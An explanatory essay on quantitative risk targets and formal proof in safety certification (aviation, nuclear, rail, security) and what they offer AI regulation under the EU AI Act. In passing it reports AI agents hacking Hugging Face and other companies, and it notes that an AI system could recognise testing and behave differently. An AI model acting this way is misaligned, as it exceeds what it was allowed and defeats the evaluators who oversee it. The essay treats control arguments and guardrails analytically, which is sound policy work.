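The 10⁻⁹ figure goes back to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of them. They therefore wanted systems to cause no more than one such accident in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each one a hundredth of the total, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

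*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) derives the figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour another way. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million hours. If none of 100 failure conditions is to occur in that time, each must have a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. But manufacturers now build some types in the thousands. With 5,000 aircraft and 100 conditions each at that probability, we should expect about 50 catastrophic failures over the life of the fleet.

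The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. It doesn't treat the figure as a forecast or a target for the accident rate. Even a calculation that reaches 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

Regulators also require, with very few exceptions, that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. If a main component fails once in a million hours, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its backup has already failed unnoticed, the chance of losing both is 10⁻⁹ per hour, provided that the failures are independent. The manufacturer has to look for reasons why they might not be, such as a fire that could reach both components or a mistake in their shared specification.

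The FAA does not require a probability estimate where it thinks nobody can make one. It exempts emergency lighting and some escape equipment from the probability limits, because too many things can lead to an evacuation, and requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. It also considers assigning probabilities to pilots' errors infeasible, so specialists judge whether a crew would notice a failure and respond in time, sometimes using a simulator.

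That judgement can be wrong. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people after software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counteract the problem within seconds. The FAA's 2024 guidance emphasises clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times, as Congress instructed in a 2020 law on aircraft certification.

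### Why testing can't demonstrate the rate

No one can realistically measure a software failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Butler and Finelli made the standard argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a flight computer that may have at most a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A computer that just meets this limit fails on average once in ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years on average to produce a single failure, and one failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

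Developers can try to save time by fitting a curve to the decline in failures as they remove bugs, then using it to predict how reliable the program will be after further repairs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target. Waiting for the last of these bugs to cause a failure would alone take about 340,000 years.

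Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and let the three versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers working separately can find the same things difficult. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

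A modest amount of testing can't rule out such shared failures. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year-long test then has a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Someone who concluded that the versions fail independently would estimate the joint failure rate at 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than 300 times too low.

Systems that rarely have to act and that engineers can test quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month, and each test takes a tenth of a second, a system failing at the required rate would show a failure after an average of only 16 days of testing. That doesn't help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second.

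Their argument also applies to claims about formal verification. Nobody can run an experiment long enough to show that proved software achieves a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, or that proof works better than voting at that level. The choice between proof and voting has to rest on reasoning or on extrapolation from less reliable systems.

### A development level for software

Aviation authorities dealt with this problem by not requiring a failure rate for software. They use DO-178C, a standard from the aviation standards body RTCA, which has five levels, from Level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to Level E for software whose failure has no effect on safety. The level determines how much work developers have to do on requirements, reviews, tests and records.

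*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes RTCA's warning that a software level does not imply a failure rate, and that safety analysts can't use it like the failure rate of a hardware part. RTCA also gave no guidance on statistical models of software reliability, because it had no confidence in their results.

Daniels and Tudor think this was right, because software doesn't wear out and its faults can depend on circumstances that haven't arisen yet. For example, a program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and then fail on the next leap day. Other specialists, including Bev Littlewood, reply that it is uncertain when a program will receive an input that makes it fail, so probabilities still make sense. But the leap-day program shows that test conditions have to resemble future use, and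 with software it is hard to know which conditions matter.

According to Rushby's *Explaining Certification*, DO-178C has 71 objectives. Its predecessor, DO-178B, had 66, of which all applied at Level A, 65 at Level B, 57 at Level C and 28 at Level D. Rushby points out that Level A added only one objective to Level B, along with independent checks of some of the work, even though the tolerated probability of a catastrophic failure is a hundred times lower than that of a hazardous one. The objectives are about whether the software is correct, and nobody has established how more evidence of correctness translates into a lower failure rate. A probability of perfection is one proposal for connecting the two.

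The FAA relies on manufacturers' own engineers, whom it has approved, to do much of the checking. This looks like a conflict of interest, but Rushby argues that these engineers know their systems better than outsiders could, and that the FAA can involve many more people this way.

As of 2011, according to Rushby, nobody had attributed an aircraft crash in passenger service to a software error. The later 737 MAX crashes involved software, but it did what Boeing had specified, so a proof that the code met its requirements would not have prevented them.

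### What a proof can replace

RTCA published DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, with DO-178C in 2011. DO-333 allows manufacturers to use formal proofs instead of some tests. According to the *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), they can do this for as much or as little of the software as they choose.

With the agreement of the certification authorities, Airbus replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport (Moy and Ledinot, 2013, *Testing or Formal Verification*). An engineer first writes down in logic what a function may assume about its inputs and what must be true of its outputs. After the function is written in the C programming language, a proof tool tries to show that the code meets this requirement for every permitted input. The proofs took less effort overall than testing, mainly because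 Airbus could rerun them when the software changed.

Replacing the tests wasn't enough, because testing also has side benefits. DO-178C requires developers to measure which parts of the program their tests have exercised. If the tests cover every requirement but never reach some piece of code, either a requirement is missing or the code shouldn't be there. A proof about each requirement wouldn't reveal this, so manufacturers who use proofs have to do four other things:

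- show that they have verified every requirement, and justify every assumption in the proofs
- show that the requirements specify an output for every possible input
- show that no output depends on an input that it shouldn't depend on
- look for code that doesn't correspond to any requirement

The last of these requires review by people or another method that isn't formal. In general, no practical tool can find all such code without raising so many false alarms that it becomes useless.

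The proofs covered the C code, so Airbus also had to check that the compiler preserved the proved properties in the instructions that run on the aircraft. It still tested whether the functions worked together, met their deadlines and worked on the real hardware. The requirements for the whole program were written in ordinary language, so there was no formal specification to prove it against.

NASA expected manufacturers to need more guidance on adopting formal methods than the DO-333 supplement contains, so it gave Boeing and Rockwell Collins the project that produced *DO-333 Case Studies*.

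Daniels and Tudor report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency won't accept development and quality assurance as the only protection against a common fault that could disable all flight controls. The agency favours, but doesn't require, dissimilar software written by independent teams. The FAA takes a different view, and as of 2022 the two were trying to agree. The Knight and Leveson experiment gives reason to doubt that versions written by separate teams fail independently, but using them can still reduce failures.

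### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), an attempt to calculate the risk of a whole nuclear plant. It was the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment, a calculation of how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do.

The study used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Analysts estimate the probability of each basic fault from operating records or expert judgement and combine the estimates to get the probability of each accident.

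Failure probabilities are difficult to combine when faults share a cause. If one maintenance mistake can disable two pumps, multiplying their separate failure probabilities understates the chance that both fail. The same is true of two AI guardrails with a common weakness.

Before the Reactor Safety Study, Stephen Hanauer of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, wondered whether anyone knew how to do such a study properly, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The NRC was less cautious in its press release on the results, where it put the chance that a person living near a nuclear plant would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year.

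After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) concluded that the method was sound and a big improvement on earlier ones. The group couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the uncertainty was, in general, "greatly understated".

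Lewis and colleagues blamed poor data, doubtful statistics and the difficulty of estimating failures with a common cause. Such failures could have made the published risk too low. The published risk could also have been too high, because the study gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as they had done after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. Lewis and colleagues also noted that no event tree or fault tree can be mathematically complete. Analysts can only try to show that whatever they left out contributes little to the risk.

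The nuclear industry disagreed about the size of the problem. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* estimated that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars were 13 times too small. According to *WASH-1400* (1981), the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, accepted that the study had perhaps understated the uncertainty, but not necessarily "greatly". Even critics who thought reactors were safer than the study suggested agreed that its error bars might be too narrow.

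### How the NRC uses risk estimates

The NRC (1979) accepted the review's findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. But it supported wider use of risk assessment. Its staff could use the method to compare designs or find out which kinds of accident mattered most, if the data were good enough. They could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for a regulatory decision.

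An accident soon showed that the study's ranking of dangers was informative, even though its estimate of the total risk was unreliable. The study had found that small coolant leaks and human errors contributed substantially to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had criticised the NRC for giving them too little attention. Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant stuck open and let coolant escape. The operators misread the situation, and part of the reactor core melted.

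In 1989, the NRC published a draft assessment of five plants that updated the 1975 study's estimates, and this time arranged a peer review because the results would affect policy. In a 1995 policy statement, it called for more use of risk assessment in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, to complement its existing engineering rules. The NRC now describes its approach as combining numerical probabilities with engineering judgement.

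### Sizewell B

British regulators had to decide how much to trust the software in the primary protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor that started operating in 1995. The original aim was a probability of failure on demand of at most 1 in 10,000, but the final safety argument needed only 1 in 1,000.

The regulator required the supplier to show that it had developed the software well, and required people independent of the supplier to examine the finished product. Analysts used a set of tools called MALPAS to compare the source code with its specification. Others compared the source code with the instructions stored in the computer's memory, to check that the compiler had translated it correctly. Engineers tested the system on simulated accidents.

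Testing can show whether a protection system meets a target of 1 in 1,000. Protection systems seldom have to act, so engineers can test many demands in a reasonable time, much as in Butler and Finelli's exception. Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that people can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims about software reliability.

The plant's hardwired secondary system covers the more frequent kinds of fault, so the plant didn't have to rely on the software alone. Regulators could therefore accept a modest claim for the primary system, by the same reasoning that applies to two different channels.

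### Integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems in industry, connects numerical targets with development methods. It has four safety integrity levels, each with one range for systems that rarely have to act and another for systems that work continuously. Daniels and Tudor reproduce these ranges, together with the failure-free experience that would support a claim for existing software with 95% confidence:

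| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Demands without a failure | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

The amounts of experience correspond to the strict end of each range. For level 4, three billion hours is about 340,000 years, so in practice nobody can use experience to support the claim for a system that runs continuously. The standard also recommends development methods for each level, and recommends formal methods most strongly at level 4. As in aviation, there is a gap between the methods and the numbers.

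Daniels and Tudor add that a million copies running for an hour each are not equivalent to one copy running for a million hours, because some faults appear only after a long time. For instance, a program may fail when a counter reaches its maximum.

### Paris Metro line 14

Line 14 of the Paris metro opened in 1998 with driverless trains. Matra Transport developed the safety-critical software using the B method, in which engineers build a program and its proof together.

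Engineers using the method start with an abstract model and state the properties that must always hold, for example that the doors open only when the train is stopped at a platform. They then add detail in steps, proving at each step that the more detailed model still behaves as the previous one allows. The last model is detailed enough for a tool to translate into ordinary program code. For line 14, this produced about 86,000 lines of Ada code and required nearly 28,000 proofs, many of them automatic.

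Matra did not test the individual units of the proved code. The engineers still tested the complete system, and RATP, which operates the metro, carried out its own checks. The project's engineers reported that later testing found no errors in the proved code.

The proofs did not cover faults in the computer itself, so the trains used a coded processor, which attaches a check value to the data and detects most errors in the calculation. If the processor detects an error, the train stops. Stopping is usually safe for a train, so the designers had a simple fallback that aircraft designers don't have.

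### Security certificates

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, requires formal methods at the highest of its seven assurance levels. A licensed laboratory examines the product, and a national authority issues the certificate.

At level 7, developers need a formal model of the security policy, a formal specification and a formal description of the design, with proofs that these agree. They don't have to prove that the program code matches the design. The laboratory runs its own tests and looks for weaknesses that a highly capable attacker could exploit.

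Level 7 certification is expensive, and most products stay well below it. Countries that recognise one another's certificates normally do so only up to level 2, or up to level 4 for products that follow certain jointly developed requirements. Although a machine-checked proof is valid in any country, an authority that relies on a foreign level 7 certificate also has to trust the laboratory's tests and its judgement of the specification.

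### Where numbers and proofs carried weight

Regulators relied most on probability estimates for hardware such as pumps and valves, because these parts fail often enough to leave records. For whole plants, the NRC used the estimates more to compare risks than to decide whether the total risk was acceptable. It gave the 1975 estimate of total risk less weight because failures with a shared cause and accident sequences left out of the analysis could change the result by an unknown amount, however good the data on individual parts were.

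Proofs replaced tests where engineers could state precisely what a piece of software should do. At Airbus and on line 14, these pieces were small, and people had worked out their requirements through a longer process of design and review. Neither project used the proofs to show that the whole aircraft or railway was safe. Both still tested the assembled system, because the proofs didn't cover the hardware or how the parts worked together.

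The record doesn't show how much any one kind of evidence contributed. Aircraft software had a good record before DO-333 allowed proofs to replace tests, so proofs can't explain most of that record. Rushby also credits thorough accident investigations, experienced manufacturers and the fact that aircraft designs change slowly and resemble one another. A new industry can adopt the same standards much faster than it can acquire that experience.

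## What can AI regulators and safety cases use?

An aircraft manufacturer can look up in DO-178C how much verification each level of software needs. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that developers of frontier AI models have no such standard, so they have to decide for themselves how much evidence of safety is enough. Regulators in the European Union can now demand that evidence and make a developer withdraw a model, but EU rules still let developers choose most of the evidence and the level of risk they will accept.

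### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including large cyberattacks, attacks with chemical or biological weapons, and people losing control of a model. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but most relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risks. Yoshua Bengio was one of the independent experts who led the drafting.

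Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed must identify the risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and repeat these steps.

The analysis must estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be numerical, such as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros. It can also be a single word such as "moderate", or a box in a grid of likelihood against impact, such as "unlikely" and "high impact".

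The developer decides what is acceptable by defining risk tiers for each kind of harm. The tiers describe what a model can do, such as guide a beginner through a serious cyberattack, and can optionally include estimates of risk. The developer has to explain why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin. The margin covers improvements to the model after the assessment, abilities that the tests failed to bring out, and users who get around the safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. An engineer can measure how much the water pressure in a pipe varies and choose a margin accordingly, but it is much harder to know how much a test of an AI model has missed.

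CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose the acceptable level of risk themselves but must do so in advance, so they can't adjust it to suit a particular release. They can revise their criteria later, but they must record what changed and give the new version to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

A proof can count as a safeguard under the Code, whose examples of safeguards include techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about a model's behaviour. Developers don't have to use these techniques, but they must use state-of-the-art methods for estimating risk, which the Code defines as methods at the forefront of research that go beyond what most developers already do. If someone showed that a predictor like Scientist AI estimated harm better than panels of experts, the AI Office could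 argue, without any change to the Code, that developers should use something equally good.

The AI Office receives the evidence in a model report, and most of it comes from tests. The report has to contain all the relevant test results, explain how the testers got them, and give at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each test. It also compares the risks with and without safeguards and includes any available reports from outside evaluators. The public gets at most a summary, so other researchers can't check most of the evidence.

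The developer must also justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable, and list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer must update the report. This is similar to monitoring the assumptions of a proof, except that the conditions are in ordinary language and nobody has shown that the list is complete.

### High-risk systems

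The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used as a safety component in the supply of water or electricity. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the supplier of such a system to reduce the risks until those that remain are "judged to be acceptable". The supplier must also test the system against "probabilistic thresholds" that it sets in advance.

This comes closer to requiring a number, but the supplier chooses the threshold, and it may be for errors rather than harm. For example, a camera system that reads the level of a water tank might have to be within 5 litres of the true level in 99% of test pictures. That figure alone wouldn't show how likely the tank is to overflow. These duties also haven't started yet for infrastructure. According to the law firm Steptoe, recent amendments delayed them until 2 December 2027.

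So neither the Code nor Article 9 requires a proof or a numerical probability of harm. Some products, such as driverless vehicles, have their own rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out an approval procedure for these vehicles, and guidance from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has an appendix on safety targets and acceptance criteria.

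### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and use these powers only if those aren't enough.

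The Commission could open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December 2026, over AI agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other companies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). An investigation would be the first serious test, and might show how thorough the Commission expects a risk assessment to be.

The AI Office has some expertise in formal methods. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, had become the office's Lead Scientific Adviser. Abate co-authored the guaranteed-safe AI paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports the office.

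The EU AI Office may not have enough staff, however. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Staffing affects what kind of evidence the office can use. With a proof, the staff only have to examine the specification and the world model. An estimate of harm from a frontier model takes experts much longer to assess, and they may have to produce their own estimate for comparison.

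### How a safety case works

A developer can present its justification as a safety case, which divides one main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each of them directly. At each division, the developer explains why the smaller claims, if true, would establish the larger one.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines a safety case whose main claim is that releasing a model does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. That claim rests on two smaller ones: that the model would give attackers no real help with conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. The evidence might include an experiment in which volunteers try to break into a test network with and without the model.

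This is an inability argument, which claims that the system isn't capable of the harm. A control argument accepts that the system is capable of it and claims that safeguards will prevent it. A trustworthiness argument claims that the system won't cause the harm even though it could. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, nobody could make an inability argument about hacking for those agents. Proof certificates and guardrails mostly support control arguments, since they limit what a capable system can do. LawZero's theorem about training would belong in a trustworthiness argument for the predictor behind a guardrail.

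Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. Developers tend to have blind spots about their own systems, so some reviewers should come from outside the company.

The researchers examined a fragment of a safety case. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to be right, so 95% confidence in its conclusion would require about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). They doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% for a judgement about future events, and a complete safety case has many more than seven components. Several independent arguments for the same claim might help, because if one failed, the others could still support the claim.

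Confidence that a machine-checked proof's conclusion follows from its assumptions can plausibly exceed 99.3%, but each assumption about the world counts as another component.

A developer can also choose how strong a claim to make. "The model poses no cyber risk" would be very reassuring, but few people would be confident of it. "The probability of more than a billion euros of damage is at most 1%" is easier to support, if anyone can justify the 1%. A developer that claims a probability like this should make the number part of the claim and argue for it, instead of attaching a confidence score to a finished argument.

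The same work used a version of the Delphi method to try to make confidence scores more repeatable. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates, see one another's reasons and then revise. Here, language models took the place of the experts. Other people can rerun a panel of models and read its reasoning, which they can't do with an expert's private judgement. But a repeatable estimate can still be wrong, and panel members that are copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

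### An AI agent in a power utility

Suppose an electricity company lets an AI agent fix bugs and install updates in the software that operates the circuit breakers at its substations. If a breaker closes while a crew is repairing the line, the current could kill them. If a faulty update spreads to every substation, a town could lose power. The company wants to claim that in the coming year, the agent's changes will never make the software switch on a line under repair and will have at most a 1% chance of causing a serious blackout.

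The AI Act might not treat this agent as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes a narrow test, in which the supplier must intend the system to be a safety component. *Recital 55* of the Act explains that safety components directly protect infrastructure, people or property. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classes a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about shutdowns as high-risk, but not one that forecasts grid imbalances, because a bad forecast could affect the electricity supply only indirectly. An agent that maintains software might also fall outside the category, and Article 9 would then not apply to it even after 2027. If the developer of the underlying model has signed the Code, it would still have to report a serious and irreversible grid disruption involving its model within two days.

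The company's safety case needs several kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Main evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The software never tells a breaker to close while its lockout flag is set | A proof certificate for every change | Whether the flag is right and the breaker obeys |
| No change reaches a substation without a valid certificate | A proof about the installation program, and attempts to break in | Routes into the network that nobody thought of |
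| Changes that break no formal rule are unlikely to cause a blackout | Harm estimates, trial runs and records of earlier changes | Rare faults that trials don't reveal |
| Crews set the flag before they start work | Training, inspections and physical locks | Mistakes under pressure |
| Operators can restore the old software in time | Drills | Conditions that the drills didn't include |
| A 1% risk of a blackout is acceptable | A decision by the company, its regulator and the people affected | Whether the people most at risk had a say |

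The lockout rule is well suited to formal proof because engineers can define it precisely in terms of commands and flags. As with proof-carrying code, the agent has to send a certificate with each change. But if a worker forgets to set the flag, the software could obey the rule and still electrocute a colleague.

Many harmful changes would not break any such rule. For example, if the agent made the operators' alarm screen refresh once a minute instead of every two seconds, operators might notice an overloaded line too late. Nobody has formally defined a screen that lets people understand an emergency in time, but a predictor given the proposed change can estimate how likely it is to contribute to a blackout.

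If the agent makes 1,000 changes a year, the 1% limit allows each one an average risk of 1 in 100,000. Testing that figure directly would take about 300,000 changes without a blackout, or 300 years.

The company could instead try each change at one substation first and keep the old software ready. A blackout would then happen only if a change had a serious fault, the trial missed it, and operators failed to restore the old version. If the probabilities of these three failures are 1 in 100, 1 in 20 and 1 in 50, multiplying them gives 1 in 100,000. To have 95% confidence in each figure, the company would need 300 changes without a serious fault, 60 planted faults that the trials all catch, and 150 successful drills in restoring the old version.

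This is far more practical than waiting 300 years, but the result is weaker than it looks. The company can be only 85% confident that all three figures hold, because the doubts about each one add up. Multiplying the figures also assumes that operators recover just as well from the faults that trials miss. A fault that appears only at peak demand in winter would pass a trial in June, and in January the operators might have very little time to react. Planted faults may also be easier to catch than real ones.

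The company can check the predictor's calibration on an event more common than a blackout, such as engineers reversing a change within a month. Good results would justify using the predictor to decide which changes need a longer trial or a closer look from an engineer, but they wouldn't prove that its blackout estimates are right.

### Should the law require a number?

Max Tegmark, the physicist who proposed proofs for DNA synthesis machines, argues in his talk *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence should be illegal without provable safety bounds, or at least quantitative ones. He compares this to the rule that companies can't sell medicines without figures for their side effects. In his view, ordinary guardrails aren't enough against a superintelligent opponent because they don't guarantee safety.

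Tegmark plans to get proofs by letting a neural network learn a task, then having another AI extract what it learned as ordinary code that a verifier can handle. He and Ziming Liu used an automated process to turn a network trained to add binary numbers into a Python program. They then proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly, including ones that weren't in the training data. The example shows that the method can work, but addition has an exact definition that everyone accepts, which most of the dangerous uses of AI lack.

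The comparison with medicines works best for common harms. A trial with a few thousand patients can show that a side effect is rare, and regulators can accept the result without fully understanding how the drug works. But nobody can use a trial like that to measure the risk of a nuclear war, one of Tegmark's examples. An AI system could also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which a drug can't do.

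*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) makes the more detailed case for using numbers. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might prohibit a model from raising the probability of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold only states what a model can do before its developer must add safeguards. Two capability thresholds, one for hacking and one for persuasion, could allow very different amounts of harm without anyone noticing, whereas risk thresholds in the same units would show the difference. Risk thresholds would also commit a company to a limit before it knows its results, while letting it choose the cheapest way to stay below that limit.

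Koessler and her co-authors think the strongest objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst harms are rare or have never happened. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about likely attackers.

Suppose a government decides that a model may cause at most ten additional serious break-ins at hospitals a year. If 1,000 criminal groups would use the model, it can raise each group's yearly chance of success by at most one percentage point. If 5,000 groups would use it, the limit is 0.2 points. Reliably detecting even a one-point rise, from 5% to 6%, would take an experiment with about 8,000 volunteers using the model and 8,000 working without it. A developer would more likely test whether the model can break into a realistic test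 network by itself, and treat success as a sign that the risk is near the limit.

A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low estimate, and estimates depend so much on judgement that the company can probably produce one. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates, or require outside assessors and ask each about only one step towards the harm. For a biological attack, one person might estimate how much a model helps with planning and another how much it helps with obtaining materials. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily push the overall estimate below a threshold. But errors in the individual steps still multiply. If five assessors all rely on the same optimistic briefing and each gives half the true probability, the combined estimate is 32 times too low.

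Others object that a general-purpose model, like electricity, has too many uses for its developer to foresee or answer for. Koessler and colleagues partly agree, but reply that regulators can limit which harms count. For example, regulators could count only large-scale harm from a single event, where a court could not hold another company between the developer and the harm responsible.

Someone also has to choose the risk limit. In one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the country and industry. For AI, the baseline for measuring risk is also disputed. If each company measures only the risk it adds to that of its competitors' models, all of them can stay within the limit while the total risk keeps rising. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies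 already make these choices implicitly whenever they release a model, and that regulators have more legitimacy to make them.

They conclude that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. Governments and companies would use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and would rely mainly on the capability thresholds. The Code similarly defines tiers by capability and lets developers add risk estimates. The NRC took a similar position on reactor risk estimates in 1979.

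This compromise weakens one argument for risk thresholds, which is that they force companies to act on their estimates. A company can ignore an estimate that is only one input to its decision. Koessler and colleagues suggest a partial solution, in which an estimate above the threshold automatically leads to some action short of a ban. The company might have to notify its board or the regulator, or pay for further tests by outsiders. The electricity company could do the same by sending every change with a high estimate to an engineer. A low estimate should not excuse a change from the proof or the trial, because that would greatly increase the incentive to underestimate the risk.

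A stricter rule is already practical for some narrow claims. A regulator could require a checked proof that a grid's control software never tells a locked-out breaker to close, because engineers agree on what that means and the proof either passes or fails. The regulator couldn't apply a 1% limit on blackouts in the same way, because two competent assessors might disagree about whether the same agent meets it.
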